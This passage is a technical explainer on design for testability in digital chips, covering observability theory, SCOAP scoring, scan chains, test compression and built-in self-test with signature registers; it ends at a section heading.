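# Design for testability and observability: building chips, plants, software and AI-generated plans so that they can be checked

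## What it means for a system to be checkable

Design for testability means including features in a system's design that will let someone check the system later. The name comes from electronics, where the practice became systematic in the 1970s, according to IEEE's overview *Design for testability*. Builders of power plants, aircraft, bridges and software do much the same thing under other names. The practice is now also relevant to plans written by AI systems, because a person who must accept or reject a long plan often has no easy way to check it. Chips are a good introduction to the ideas these fields share, because engineers can specify a chip's internals exactly but can barely access them.

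### Few pins, many states

A digital chip exchanges signals with the outside world through metal contacts called pins. Inside the chip, logic gates combine signals that are each 0 or 1, and storage cells hold a 0 or 1 from one clock step to the next. The simplest test is to put values on the input pins, run the chip, and compare the values on the output pins with those a good chip would produce.

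Testing every possible input works for a small chip without storage. *Digital Logic Testing and Testability* (Debany, 1991), a survey for the US Air Force, uses the example of the 54LS181, which does arithmetic on four-bit numbers. The chip has 14 input pins, 8 output pins, 112 gates and no storage cells. Its inputs allow 2^14, or 16,384, combinations, and a tester can try them all in well under a second.

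Storage makes a chip harder to check because the chip's behavior then depends on its state as well as its inputs, and n storage cells allow 2^n possible states. Sixty-four cells, very few for a processor, allow about 18 billion billion states, and a tester that visited a billion of them every second would need more than 580 years to visit them all. The tester also has to bring the chip to each state through ordinary operation, which can take many steps. For example, if a 32-cell counter starts at zero and adds one at each step, its last cell first changes from 0 to 1 after 2^31 steps, so the tester must wait a little over two billion steps to see whether that cell works.

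A tester who only wants to find defects does not need to visit every state, though. Each defect only has to change the value on an output pin, which takes two steps. First, the test must trigger the defect. An AND gate should output 1 only when both its inputs are 1, so if a flaw holds its output at 0, the gate is wrong only when both inputs are 1. Second, the wrong value must reach an output pin. If it enters a second AND gate whose other input is 0, that gate outputs 0 regardless, and the wrong value goes no further. If that other input comes from a storage cell that the tester cannot set, the flaw may stay hidden for a long time. Debany calls the physical defect a failure, the simplified logical description of its behavior a fault, and a difference that appears at the outputs an error.

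*Controllability* is how easily a tester can put an internal part of a system into a chosen state. *Observability* is how easily a tester can work out the state of an internal part from measurements made outside. Chip engineers treat both as degrees of difficulty and have programs that estimate them from the circuit diagram without running any test. According to *Testability Measures*, lecture slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, such a program must be faster than generating the tests to be worth using.

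Designers can raise both properties by adding *test points*, places where a checker can set or read something inside the system. *A Methodology for the Design of Testable Custom Large-Scale Integrated Circuits* (Breuer, 1985) lists them among the early improvised methods for circuit boards. Scan chains are more systematic. They link the storage cells into a line so that a tester can shift values in and out.

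### Fault models, escapes and false alarms

No tester can look for everything that might go wrong, so testing starts from a *fault model*, the list of faults that a test is meant to detect. The most common fault model for digital logic covers single signal lines stuck permanently at 0 or 1. The 54LS181 chip has 261 lines and therefore 522 such faults. Debany counts 135,720 more if two lines can be stuck at once, and the total exceeds 300 billion if up to five can. Short circuits between wires belong to a separate fault model.

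Engineers mostly stay with the 522. Debany gives two conditions under which that is reasonable: the fuller list must take prohibitively more effort to work with, and tests that detect nearly all the simple faults must also detect nearly all the complicated ones. Only measurement can settle the second condition. It holds up well for this chip. In a study that Debany cites, tests that caught every fault with one stuck line also caught more than 99.9% of those with two.

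*Fault coverage* is the share of the faults in the fault model that a test detects. Engineers usually measure it by simulation, in which a program inserts each fault into a software model of the chip, applies the test, and counts the faults that change an output. A better test would find some of the undetected faults, but others are undetectable, meaning that no test can expose them unless the designer changes the circuit, for instance by adding a test point.

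A *test escape* is a faulty item that passes its tests. Manufacturers publish little about how often this happens, but Debany reports one study of the MC6802 microprocessor. Its makers applied a test with 96.6% coverage and then a second one with 99.9%. About 8,200 chips per million passed the first and failed the second. A *false alarm* is a reported fault where there is none. For example, a dirty contact on the test equipment can make a good chip fail, or a thermometer that has drifted can indicate overheating in a cool tank. When a test compares a measurement with a limit, a stricter limit lets fewer faulty items through but rejects more good ones.

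### Checking the design, the built item and the item in use

"Has anyone tested it?" can mean at least three different things, and a yes to one of them settles little about the others.

Checking a system can include checking that the design is right and checking that each manufactured item matches the design. Debany calls the search for design errors verification, and the search for misread requirements validation. A factory test checks the manufactured items. In its usual form it cannot also check the design, because the expected answers come from a simulation of that same design. If the designer of an arithmetic chip has mixed up addition and subtraction, the simulator will predict the wrong sums, and every well-made chip will produce them and pass. Even when the design is flawless, a speck of contamination can cause a defect in a particular chip.

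The remaining job is to watch the item while it works. After chips leave the factory, they wear out and can be damaged by electrostatic discharge, radiation and other causes. Many failures also come and go. Debany cites a Carnegie Mellon study of a minicomputer in which temporary failures outnumbered permanent ones by 100 to 1 at first and by 30 to 1 once the system had matured. A test cannot directly detect a failure that is absent while the test runs, so even a thorough one-time inspection is poorly suited to finding these failures. Someone has to choose an *observable*, a quantity or event that instruments can measure during normal operation, and keep measuring it.

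The jobs also depend on one another. Engineers who design systems to survive breakdowns calculate how many spare parts they need and how the system will degrade. Debany points out that almost all of these calculations assume the hardware has no defects at the start, and that engineers seldom state this assumption. Any defects the factory test misses are therefore still present when monitoring in use begins.

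### An exact test for observability

Chip engineers took controllability and observability from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines by feedback, where both terms have an exact, yes-or-no meaning. In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), Rudolf Kalman asked what kind of information, and how much of it, an engineer needs to control a machine. He defined the *state* of a system as the smallest set of numbers that one must know now to predict its future behaviour. The *outputs* are the quantities that instruments can read directly, and a system is *completely observable* if reading them over some finite time is enough to work out the whole state.

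For a linear system, in which each number in the next state is a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in the present one, there is a mechanical way to find out. Let x(k) be the state at step k, a column of n numbers. Let the matrix A carry the state forward one step, and let the matrix C describe what the instruments read:

x(k+1) = A x(k)

y(k) = C x(k)

The first reading is C x(0), the second is C x(1) = CA x(0), the third is CA² x(0), and so on. In the course notes *Output feedback control, Observability and observer design*, Yadav sets out how n successive readings give a stack of equations for the n unknown numbers in x(0). These equations have exactly one solution when the matrix with rows C, CA, CA², …, CA^(n−1) has full rank, meaning that it has n rows of which none is a weighted sum of the others.

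If the rank is lower, some nonzero change to the starting state gives zero when multiplied by every row. Two copies of the system whose starting states differ by that change then produce identical readings at every step. Waiting longer does not help. Kalman showed, for a single instrument, that once a new row is a weighted sum of the earlier ones, all later rows are too. Known inputs do not affect whether the starting state can be determined, because the observer can subtract their effect.

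Consider an object that moves along a track at constant velocity. Its state has two numbers, position and velocity. With one reading per second, each step adds the velocity to the position and leaves the velocity alone, so A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The designer can choose among several instruments:

| The instrument reads | C | CA | Rank | The readings reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| position | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | position and velocity |
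| position plus velocity | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | 2 | position and velocity |
| velocity | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | velocity only |

With a position gauge, readings of 10 metres and then 13 metres a second apart show that the object started at 10 metres and moves at 3 metres per second. With a speedometer, every reading is 3, which fits an object that started anywhere on the track. A better speedometer would not help, but one position reading or a record of where the object set out would supply the missing information. Yadav works through the same three cases in continuous time, using rates of change instead of successive readings, and gets the same ranks.

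Whether a system is observable can depend on when it is measured as well as on what is measured. *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, by Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, gives the example of a particle that swings back and forth and has its position measured at regular intervals. Normally these readings are enough to work out the velocity too. But if the interval is exactly half the period of the swing, the readings alternate between one value and its negative whatever the velocity, and the rank of the observability matrix drops from 2 to 1.

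Controllability has a similar test. The matrices B, AB, …, A^(n−1)B must together have rank n, where B describes how the inputs act on the state. A system can pass one test and fail the other, and parts of the same system can differ in which test they pass. Kalman's *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963) gives the example of a simple circuit with a coil and a capacitor of matched values. The sum of the coil's magnetic flux and the capacitor's charge responds to the applied voltage but never affects the current that an outside meter reads. Their difference affects that current but does not respond to the voltage.

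In the same paper, Kalman proved that experiments at the inputs and outputs identify only the part of a linear system that is both controllable and observable. Such experiments may not even show whether the system is stable, because a stable system and an unstable one can respond identically to every test pulse. He saw the same abstract facts in an earlier theorem by E. F. Moore about idealised digital machines that no experiment can tell apart, so the limit applies to machines like chips as well as to moving objects.

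Because real instruments have errors, observability is a matter of degree as well as a yes-or-no property. Suppose the position gauge may be wrong by a metre either way. Two readings one second apart then give a velocity that may be wrong by 2 metres per second, which is useless for an object moving at 3. Taking the readings a hundred seconds apart cuts the error to 0.02 metres per second, but the rank is 2 in both cases. This is a good reason for chip engineers to grade observability by difficulty, and anyone who specifies instruments has to require an accuracy and a time limit as well as the rank.

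### Which faults, which checker, what budget

A contract requirement that a system "shall be testable" is definite only if the contract also lists the faults to look for, specifies who or what will check for them and with what access, and limits the money and time for checking.

A test that covers the 54LS181's full fault list of 522 stuck-line faults is not designed to find a path that computes the right value too slowly. Some failures slow down only a few paths, but Debany notes that speed tests generally try only a selection of paths, on the assumption that a shift in speed affects the whole chip.

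Checkability depends just as much on the checker. Some defective chips made in CMOS, the dominant circuit technology, appear to work correctly but draw a very large current from the power supply under certain conditions. A tester who compares only the output pins may well pass these chips, but one who also measures the supply current will catch them. Debany reports that this method finds some classes of failure that no other procedure does, because it gives a view of essentially every electrical node at once.

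Hogg (2025) notes in *Advanced Control Systems* that the designer chooses what to measure and that each additional output adds cost. Testing time also adds cost. According to Debany, most test sequences quickly reach a coverage of perhaps 90%, then use the vast majority of their steps moving towards 100%.

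## Reading and setting a chip's internal state with scan chains

The faults that require most of a test's steps are usually on signal lines that are hard to set or observe from the chip's pins. A test engineer therefore starts by finding those lines in the circuit diagram, while test points are still easy to add.

### Scoring how hard a line is to reach

Lawrence Goldstein of Sandia National Laboratories published a method in 1979 for scoring how hard a circuit's signal lines are to control and observe. Goldstein and Thigpen (1980) described the program that applies it, SCOAP (Sandia Controllability/Observability Analysis Program). SCOAP gives every signal line six scores, and a higher score means more difficulty. Three scores measure how hard it is to set the line to 0, set it to 1, and observe it through the logic gates. The other three count roughly how many times the tester must clock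 the storage cells to do the same things.

The gate scores follow simple rules. Setting an input pin to 0 or to 1 scores 1, and observing an output pin scores 0. The program works forward from the input pins to score setting, then backward from the output pins to score observing. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County, or UMBC, teaches rules that come to this for an AND gate:

set the output to 1 = the sum of the scores for setting each input to 1, plus 1

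set the output to 0 = the lowest score for setting any one input to 0, plus 1

observe one input = the score for observing the output, plus the scores for setting all the other inputs to 1, plus 1

To get a 1 out of an AND gate, the tester has to set every input to 1, but to get a 0 the tester only has to set the easiest input to 0. To observe one input, the tester has to hold all the others at 1, since a 0 on any of them would hide it. The extra 1 in each rule counts the additional gate the signal has passed through.

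For an AND gate with eight inputs, all of them chip inputs, and an output that the tester can read directly, setting the output to 1 scores 8 + 1 = 9, setting it to 0 scores 1 + 1 = 2, and observing one input scores 0 + 7 + 1 = 8. If eight such gates feed a ninth, and only the ninth gate's output reaches a pin, setting that output to 1 scores 8 × 9 + 1 = 73. To observe one chip input, the tester must hold the other seven first-layer gates at 1, so observing the output of that input's gate scores 7 × 9 + 1 = 64, and observing the input itself scores 64 + 7 + 1 = 72.

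SCOAP plots the scores of all the lines, and the engineer looks at the worst ones. *State-of-the-Art Assessment of Testing and Testability of Custom LSI/VLSI Circuits* (Breuer and Carlan, 1982) reproduces the result for a seven-stage shift register with feedback. The hardest line to set, at the end of the longest feedback path, scored 62. One deeply buried line was much harder to observe than the rest, which made it a good place for a test point.

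SCOAP is fast because it treats a gate's inputs as independent, but this sometimes makes its scores badly wrong. The UMBC slides give a circuit with three input pins, A, B and C. One AND gate combines A with B, and another combines B with C. An OR gate, which outputs 1 when any of its inputs is 1, combines both results with B. The output always equals B, so A never affects it. To observe A, a tester would need B to be 1 so that A passes through the AND gate, and also 0 so that B doesn't hold the OR gate's output at 1. SCOAP adds up the difficulty of meeting these two requirements but doesn't check whether they conflict. It gives A an observability score of 6, which is better than the 8 it gives the perfectly testable gate above.

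Such cases are easy to find, according to *Good Controllability and Observability Do Not Guarantee Good Testability* (1983). The scores also have no natural scale. TMEAS, a program from Bell Laboratories, gives an eight-input gate a controllability of 1/128 on a scale from 0 to 1, while SCOAP gives the same gate two scores, 9 and 2. The scores help designers decide where to look and compare two versions of a design, but a contract that required a score below some number would guarantee very little.

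### Why engineers moved beyond test points

The obvious remedy for a bad line is to give it its own pin. Breuer and Carlan describe a fix of this kind for the 32-cell counter, whose last cell changes only after 2^31 steps. It splits the counter into four stages of eight cells and gives each stage its own control input, which cuts the longest count from about 4.3 billion steps to 256.

That takes four inputs for one counter, and a chip has few pins to spare. Several control inputs can share a pin, but observation points are harder to combine because merging two signals tends to corrupt the information in both. Designers found ways around the shortage. In the 3870, a one-chip microcomputer of the period, a single test pin turned two ordinary ports into an input to and an output from the main internal data bus. But designers had to invent each such trick for a particular chip, and they could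 not be sure in advance that it would be enough. Tahoori (2019), in the lecture *Design for Testability*, puts the limit of these improvised methods at roughly 90% fault coverage.

Making a circuit easy to test can also require too much circuitry. Breuer and Carlan cite a 1972 design by Reddy that can carry out any logic function and needs at most 3n + 4 patterns to test, where n is the number of inputs and a *pattern* is one set of test values. With 32 inputs, that is 100 patterns, compared with more than four billion to try every combination of inputs. But the design needs so many gates that it is impractical for most purposes. They think a usable method should add no more than 10 to 20% to the circuitry, use very few pins, leave normal performance unchanged and work with ordinary test equipment.

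### The scan chain

Scan design meets most of these demands. Williams and Angell published the first complete description in 1973, although versions of the idea were already in use. The design replaces each ordinary storage cell with a scan cell, which has a small switch, called a multiplexer, in front of its data input. In normal mode the switch connects the input to the chip's logic, which supplies the cell's next value. In test mode it connects the input to the output of the previous cell, so that all the cells form a line. At each clock step in test mode, every value moves one place along the line, a new value enters from an input pin and an old one leaves at an output pin.

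Suppose that eight storage cells feed an eight-input AND gate and a ninth cell stores the gate's output. None of the nine connects directly to a pin. The tester links them into a chain, with the ninth cell last, and proceeds as follows:

1. Switch to test mode and clock the chip nine times, shifting in a 1 for each of the eight cells that feed the gate. The ninth cell can hold anything.
2. Switch to normal mode and set any ordinary input pins the test needs.
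3. Clock the chip once. The ninth cell now stores what the AND gate produced.
4. Switch back to test mode, shift the contents out, and compare them with the values a good chip would give.

The value from the ninth cell should be 1, but it is 0 if a flaw holds any of the gate's inputs or its output at 0. Eight more patterns, each with a single 0 in a different place, catch an input or output stuck at 1. Together, the nine patterns detect every fault in which a single line of this gate is stuck. Each response leaves the chain as the next pattern enters, so the nine patterns take 10 × 9 + 9 = 99 clock steps.

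The wrong value also appears at a known position in the stream, so the engineer knows which cell stored it and can start looking for the defect in the logic that feeds that cell. The chain itself may be faulty too, so testers check it first by shifting through a sequence such as 00110011, which passes every possible pair of consecutive values through each cell.

Reading the cells this way interrupts normal work and replaces the chip's contents. According to NASA's guide to custom chips, the computer maker Sperry Univac avoided this by using a separate register that copied up to 64 internal values while the machine ran, then shifted out the copy. Fujitsu gave each cell an address, as in a computer memory, so that a tester could reach one cell without moving the others. This needed three or four gates per cell and 10 to 20 pins, or about six pins if the address went in one bit at a time.

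### How IBM made scan a rule

If the clock signal reaches one cell in a scan chain slightly later than its neighbor, a value can run through two cells in a single step. IBM dealt with this in level-sensitive scan design (LSSD), which Eichelberger and Williams (1977) presented at the Design Automation Conference in New Orleans. Their paper, *A Logic Design Structure for LSI Testability*, describes storage that works correctly regardless of how fast signals rise or how long wires delay them. All the storage cells, except those in large memory arrays, can also work as a shift register.

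Each LSSD cell has two parts, L1 and L2, and three clocks. In normal mode, clock C loads a value from the logic into L1. In test mode, clock A loads L1 from the previous cell, and clock B then copies L1 into L2. Clocks A and B are never on at the same time, so a value moves exactly one cell each time, however slow the wires are. Abraham (2020), in lectures on *VLSI Design*, lists several rules that designers must follow to preserve this property, for example that no clock may be combined with another clock and that a clock may not feed a cell's data input.

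Before LSSD, a designer added test points by studying a finished circuit and choosing the places that seemed worst. LSSD's rules instead had the designer treat every storage cell alike from the start, whatever the chip was for. The University of Porto's *Scan design techniques* defines structured methods as those that let a tester force the circuit into any state in a small, fixed number of steps, regardless of its present state and of any fault in the logic between the cells.

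According to Breuer and Carlan, scan was widely used by 1982, especially by makers of mainframe computers. Other companies were slower to adopt it. According to Design & Reuse, an industry website, some insiders expected every chip to use scan, but this did not happen because scan added logic and delay, and testing came second to other design goals.

### Letting software write the tests

Scan lets an engineer test a chip as if it had no memory. The tester can set the value in any scan cell, so the cell's output serves as an input pin, and can read the value in any cell, so the cell's input serves as an output pin. The logic between the cells has no storage, so its response depends only on its current inputs. A test-generation program therefore needs to find only one pattern for each fault or group of faults, rather than a long sequence that puts the chip into the right state.

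Automatic test pattern generation finds those patterns. The program picks a fault from the fault model and works out which values would trigger it and which would carry its effect to an output. It then traces these values back through the gates to the inputs. If two of them require different values on the same line, it goes back and tries another route, and it can use SCOAP's scores to choose the one likely to be easiest. Once it has a pattern, it simulates the pattern against the remaining faults, removes any that the pattern also detects, and picks the next fault. *Targeted Wearout Attacks in Microprocessor Cores* (2025) puts the total at thousands of patterns or more, depending on the circuit.

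UMBC's *Design for Testability and Scan* compares testing with and without scan on a very small circuit, a counter that runs through three states and has 42 possible faults. Without scan, the software produced 35 tests, which detected 36 of the faults. No test at the pins could expose the other six. With scan, 12 patterns detected all 42 faults and one in the scan circuitry. Running these patterns and checking the scan chain took 44 clock steps.

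Part of the extra coverage comes from faults that do no harm at the time of the test. If no sequence at the pins can expose a fault, a chip with that fault works correctly for anyone who uses it through the pins. The counter's two storage cells have four possible states, but it uses only three. Scan can set the fourth, so a scan test can reject a chip for misbehaving in a state it would never enter. This matters to a buyer who pays for rejected chips, although the defect may still be worth finding because a physical flaw can get worse with use. Abraham lists similar problems with testing at speed, where tests may exercise signal paths that are never used, under conditions that differ from normal operation.

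Removing memory from the problem does not always make it easy. Fujiwara (1990) proved in *Computational Complexity of Controllability/Observability Problems for Combinational Circuits* that deciding whether a test for a fault exists remains NP-complete even for a restricted class of circuits without storage. So no known method is fast on all of them, and most computer scientists believe none exists. In practice, the software finds most patterns quickly and gives up on some faults after a time limit, which is one reason reported coverage stops short of 100%.

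Researchers are still trying to improve the search for test patterns. *InF-ATPG* (2025) applies reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, and still cites Goldstein's 1979 paper. *DEFT* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no choices with continuous quantities, so that a computer can improve a pattern by small adjustments, much as it trains a neural network. It reports 35% more detected faults with 19.3% fewer fixed 0s and 1s. Coverage cannot exceed 100%, so the patterns used for comparison must have found at most 74% of the faults in question. The result is therefore better evidence about hard faults or tight limits than about a complete factory test.

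### Test time and compression

Shifting takes up nearly all of the test time. With N cells in one chain and P patterns, a test takes about (P + 1) × N + P clock steps, because each pattern needs N steps of shifting and one normal step, and the last response takes N more steps to shift out. A chip with 100,000 cells and 1,000 patterns needs about 100 million steps, which take about 2 seconds at 50 MHz (50 million steps a second). Tahoori gives 10 to 200 MHz as common shifting speeds.

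Two seconds per chip is a long time on an expensive test machine when a factory makes millions of chips. The usual remedy is to split the chain into shorter chains and shift them all at the same time. With 100 chains of 1,000 cells, the same test takes 1,001 × 1,000 + 1,000 steps, or about 1 million, and finishes in 0.02 seconds. But 100 chains need 100 input pins and 100 output pins, and the tester still has to store and send all 100 million values.

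*Test compression* works because a test for one fault needs particular values in only a few scan cells. The software normally fills the rest at random. If a pattern fixes 1% of 100,000 cells, only 1,000 of its values matter. The designer can therefore put a small circuit called a decompressor between the pins and the chains to spread a few values from the tester over many cells.

For example, suppose a decompressor feeds three chains from two pins, which carry the values a and b. The first chain receives a, the second receives b, and the third receives 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they are equal. If a pattern needs a 1 in the first chain and a 0 in the third, the software solves for a = 1 and b = 1, and the second chain gets a 1 that the pattern did not require. If a pattern needs a 1 in all three chains, there is no solution, and the software has to cover the same faults with two patterns.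 Real decompressors also mix in values from earlier clock steps, which gives the software more ways to satisfy a pattern, but it still has to solve a set of linear equations. The more cells a pattern fixes, the more likely the equations are to have no solution.

In the example chip, 10 input pins could feed 1,000 chains of 100 cells each. The test would need about 101,000 steps, or 2 milliseconds at 50 MHz, if the number of patterns did not grow. Each pattern would take 10 × 100 = 1,000 values from the tester, just enough for a pattern that fixes 1% of the cells. Published results for industrial chips agree with this estimate, with compression reducing the data by factors of roughly 30 to 500 where patterns fixed between 3% and 0.2% of the cells. Fewer fixed values allow more compression, so the reduction reported for DEFT would matter if it holds up on large chips.

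Even simple sharing can work well. Lecture slides from the University of Cincinnati report an experiment on a group of benchmark circuits with 6,587 storage cells in all. The test took 1,850,947 clock steps with one chain through all the cells, and 485,568 with a separate chain and data input for each circuit. When the separate chains shared one input and received identical values, it took 495,936 steps. The software needed 287 patterns instead of 281, and its measure of test quality stayed at 100%.

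The responses have to leave the chip too, so a second circuit, the compactor, merges many chains into a few output pins. This speeds up testing but loses some of the observability that scan provides. For example, the compactor might output 1 when an odd number of chains deliver a 1. One wrong value then changes the output, but two wrong values that arrive together cancel out, so the merging can create test escapes. A cell whose value nobody can predict, for example because nothing has ever set it, makes the whole merged output for that step unusable. An engineer who sees an error also can't tell right away which chain it came from.

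### What scan costs

Agrawal and Bushnell (2001), in *VLSI Test*, estimate the fraction of area that scan adds as 4N / (G + 10N), where N is the number of storage cells and G the number of other gates. They count each storage cell as 10 gates and its scan circuitry as 4 more. With 100,000 other gates and 2,000 cells, the overhead is 6.7%. It depends heavily on how much of the chip is storage. For a chip with 100,000 cells, the overhead would be 10% with 3 million other gates and 20% with 1 million. The formula leaves out the wires that link the cells, so the true figure may differ. Tahoori puts the overhead at about 10%, and Breuer and Carlan put it at no more than 10% in 1982.

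Scan chains slow a chip mainly because every signal entering a storage cell has to pass through the multiplexer. Agrawal and Bushnell put this delay at about two gate delays, plus 5 to 6% because each cell's output has to drive one more connection. The slowest path sets the chip's clock speed, and MCADCafe's *Scan Test* notes that the multiplexer's delay reduces the time available on that path. Two gate delays are 5% of a path 40 gates long and 10% of one 20 gates long, so the fastest designs lose the largest share of their speed. Tahoori puts the overall slowdown at about 5%.

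Scan chains can require as few as one extra pin, which switches the chip between normal and test mode, because the data can enter and leave through pins that have other jobs in normal operation. Shifting the data can also use more power than normal operation, because a large share of the cells can change value at every step. The extra current can make the supply voltage dip, and a good chip may then fail the test. Testers therefore often shift more slowly than the chains would otherwise allow, which makes the test take longer.

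Designers can reduce the area that scan takes up by leaving some cells out of the chain. The Cincinnati slides summarize experiments by Cheng and Agrawal (1990), who found that the difficulty of test generation depended much more on the loops in which storage cells feed back into one another than on the number of gates. On a chip with 5,294 gates and 318 storage cells, the test-generation software reached 82.6% coverage without scan. Coverage rose to 97.9% with 14 well-chosen cells in a chain, and to 98.2% with 87. They measured coverage on a 20% sample of the faults. The 14 cells also cut the computing time from 11,018 seconds to 2,946, though the test grew from 948 clock steps to 39,498. This result is encouraging for designers who can make only a few cells accessible, provided that someone first analyzes where the loops are.

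Commercial design tools now insert scan chains and generate test patterns automatically. Engineers still add ordinary test points to scan-equipped chips to reach faults that the pattern-generation software has trouble testing. *Enhancing Test Efficiency through Automated ATPG-Aware Lightweight Scan Instrumentation* (2025) notes that this added logic takes significant area and slows the critical path, and proposes a lightweight addition to the circuit that leaves the existing scan path unchanged.

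### Getting the data in and out today

On large chips, the connection between the tester and the scan chains is now the bottleneck. *Optimizing Scan Test for Complex ICs*, in Semiconductor Engineering, reports that newer fault models, such as those for slow signal paths, need more test patterns, while the number of pins available for testing is falling. *A Practical Approach To DFT For Large SoCs And AI Architectures*, also in Semiconductor Engineering, explains that putting several chips in one package makes this worse, because the tester must reach the inner chips through the package's few free pins.

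One answer is to send the test data over a shared network inside the chip. Siemens, which sells such a system, says that engineers can choose the compression for each block of the chip regardless of the number of pins, and that the network gives more capacity to blocks with more data. Identical blocks can share data, which suits AI processors because they contain many identical cores. In *AI Accelerator Testing Depends On DFT Innovations* (Semiconductor Engineering, 2026), a manager at the test equipment maker Advantest argues against sending the same patterns over several sets of pins when one stream is enough.

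Scan data can also travel over the fast data links that the chip already has for normal use. In *A Scalable & Cost Efficient Next-Gen Scan Architecture*, Mangilal, Yilmaz and colleagues (2024) combine a streaming network with an NVIDIA mechanism that carries test data over a high-speed link. In 2026, engineers from Synopsys and Cisco described scan access through PCI Express, the standard connection between a computer's processor and its add-on cards (Semiconductor Engineering, *Top Stories*). A chip keeps that connection after it leaves the factory, so its owner could run scan tests on it in the field.

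Power draw has grown along with the data. The 2026 article on AI accelerators reports that some of these chips draw 1,200 amps, that future ones will draw 2,400, and that test systems must stress them at twice the levels of regular use. Heat therefore limits how many blocks a tester can exercise at once, however fast the data arrives.

### Secrets in the chain

A scan chain that lets a tester read every storage cell also lets anyone else with access to it read them. On a chip that encrypts data, some cells hold the secret key or values computed from it, so an outsider who could switch the chip into test mode might be able to work out the key. An outsider who could shift values in might put the chip into a state its designers never meant to allow.

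The simplest protection is to disable the scan path permanently after the factory test, for example by blowing a fuse on the chip, but nobody can then use the path to find out why a chip failed in service. Alternatively, the manufacturer can lock the path and let authorized testers unlock it, but the secret that unlocks it must be protected, and the lock itself may have flaws. *Secure Software/Hardware Hybrid In-Field Testing for System-on-Chip* (2024) cites attempts at better protection, including designs that encrypt the contents of the scan chain, designs that scramble them throughout the supply chain, and a storage cell made to resist scan-based attacks on circuits for RSA, a widely used encryption method.

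This choice is harder now that more chips are tested in the field. A chip that its owner can scan years after purchase needs an access path that works for its whole life, often through the same connection that carries its ordinary data. The specification for that path therefore also has to cover who may use it, how the chip will authenticate them, and which cells must be left out of the chain or cleared before anyone reads it.

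## Building the test into the system itself

A scan test needs a machine outside the chip to supply the patterns and check the responses. That machine normally stays in the factory when the chip goes into a car, an aircraft or a server. *Built-in self-test* puts both jobs inside the system, as circuits or software, and reports the result.

### When a system has to test itself

Self-test makes sense when no external tester is at hand, and when faults can develop after delivery. Both conditions apply to a car at the start of a journey. Its electronics may have developed a fault since the last drive, and nobody will connect test equipment before driving off.

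Faults also cost more to find at later stages. McDermott (2018), in *Introduction to Design For Testability (DFT) & Manufacturing Test*, puts the cost of testing or debugging a chip at 1 to 10 cents on the silicon wafer, $1 to $10 on a circuit board, and $100 to $1,000 in the field. A self-test that identifies the bad board saves some of the field cost.

The military had the same reason to want built-in testing. In *LSI/VLSI Design for Testability Analysis and General Approach*, a survey by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Lam (1982) estimates that operating and supporting a typical weapon system over about 20 years can take 50% of its life-cycle cost, compared with 35% for production. Lam also cites studies in which built-in testability cut life-cycle cost by up to 70%. That figure is hard to accept as it stands, because even a system that needed no support at all would save only the 50%,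 and the rest would have to come from cheaper development and production.

### Random patterns and signatures

A chip has no room to store the thousands of patterns that a test-generation program produces, so logic self-test generates its own patterns. The usual generator is a *linear feedback shift register*, a row of storage cells. At each clock step, the values move along by one cell and a new value, computed from the old ones, enters at one end.

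McDermott gives an example of a three-cell register that starts at 111. At each step the digits move one place to the left and the leftmost drops out. The new digit on the right is 1 if the old first and last digits differed, and 0 otherwise. The register runs through 111, 110, 101, 010, 100, 001 and 011, then returns to 111. It visits every combination except 000, which would repeat forever. With well-chosen connections, a register of k cells runs through 2^k − 1 combinations, so 32 cells give about 4.3 billion.

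The patterns are *pseudo-random*, meaning that they look irregular but the same starting value always produces the same sequence. A good chip therefore always gives the same responses. Storing all of them for comparison would take far too much memory, so a second register compresses them into a short *signature*. It works like the generator, except that an incoming response bit of 1 flips the new digit.

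Suppose a good circuit gives the response 10110 and the signature register starts at 000. The table shows how the register changes for that response and for two wrong ones.

| Response | Register after each bit | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| 10110 (correct) | 001, 011, 110, 100, 001 | 001 |
| 10010 (third bit wrong) | 001, 011, 111, 111, 110 | 110 |
| 01100 (first, second and fourth bits wrong) | 000, 001, 010, 100, 001 | 001 |

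The chip compares the signature with a stored value of 001. It rejects the circuit with one wrong bit but passes the circuit with three, because the three errors cancel out in the register.

To see how often this happens, let the response have n bits and the signature k bits. The 2^n possible responses spread evenly over the 2^k signatures, so 2^(n−k) responses share the correct signature, and only one of them is the correct response. The share of wrong responses that pass is therefore

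(2^(n−k) − 1) / (2^n − 1)

In the example this is 3/31, or about 10%. For long responses it is very close to 2^−k, which is 1 in 65,536 for a 16-bit signature and 1 in 4.3 billion for a 32-bit one. The formula treats every wrong response as equally likely, but real flaws often produce regular patterns of errors, so the true chance for a particular fault can be higher or lower. A single wrong bit always changes the signature, however long the response.

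Breuer lists simpler ways to compress a response, such as counting its 1s, but these lose more information. The correct response above has three 1s, and so do nine of the 31 wrong ones, so a count would miss three times as many wrong responses as the 3-bit signature does.

On a chip with scan chains, a complete logic self-test goes like this:

1. The control circuit saves any data that must survive and disconnects the block under test from its neighbours.
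2. It loads the generator with a fixed starting value and clears the signature register.
3. The generator fills all the scan chains at once.
4. The block runs for one or more clock steps at its normal speed, and its storage cells capture the responses.
5. The chains shift the responses into the signature register while the next pattern shifts in.
6. After a fixed number of patterns, the control circuit compares the signature with the stored one and reports pass or fail.

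Every value that reaches the signature register has to be predictable. An unknown value in a scan test spoils the merged output for one step, but in a built-in self-test it makes the final signature meaningless. Designers therefore have to find every source of unknown values, such as uninitialized memory, and block it during the test. The signature alone also does not show which cell was wrong.

McDermott also describes the built-in logic block observer (BILBO), a design that avoids most of the shifting. Two control signals switch a register among normal operation, scanning, reset and test. In test mode, the register in front of a block generates patterns while the register behind it collects the signature, so the block receives a new pattern at every clock step. At 100 MHz, a test of 100,000 patterns takes 1 millisecond, compared with about 0.1 seconds when the patterns are shifted through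 chains of 100 cells.

The 2^−k estimate applies only to faults that make at least one response bit wrong. If no test pattern triggers a fault, every response is correct and so is the signature, however long the register. McDermott's claim that a block producing the expected signature is fault-free with high probability is therefore too strong.

### Faults that random patterns rarely trigger

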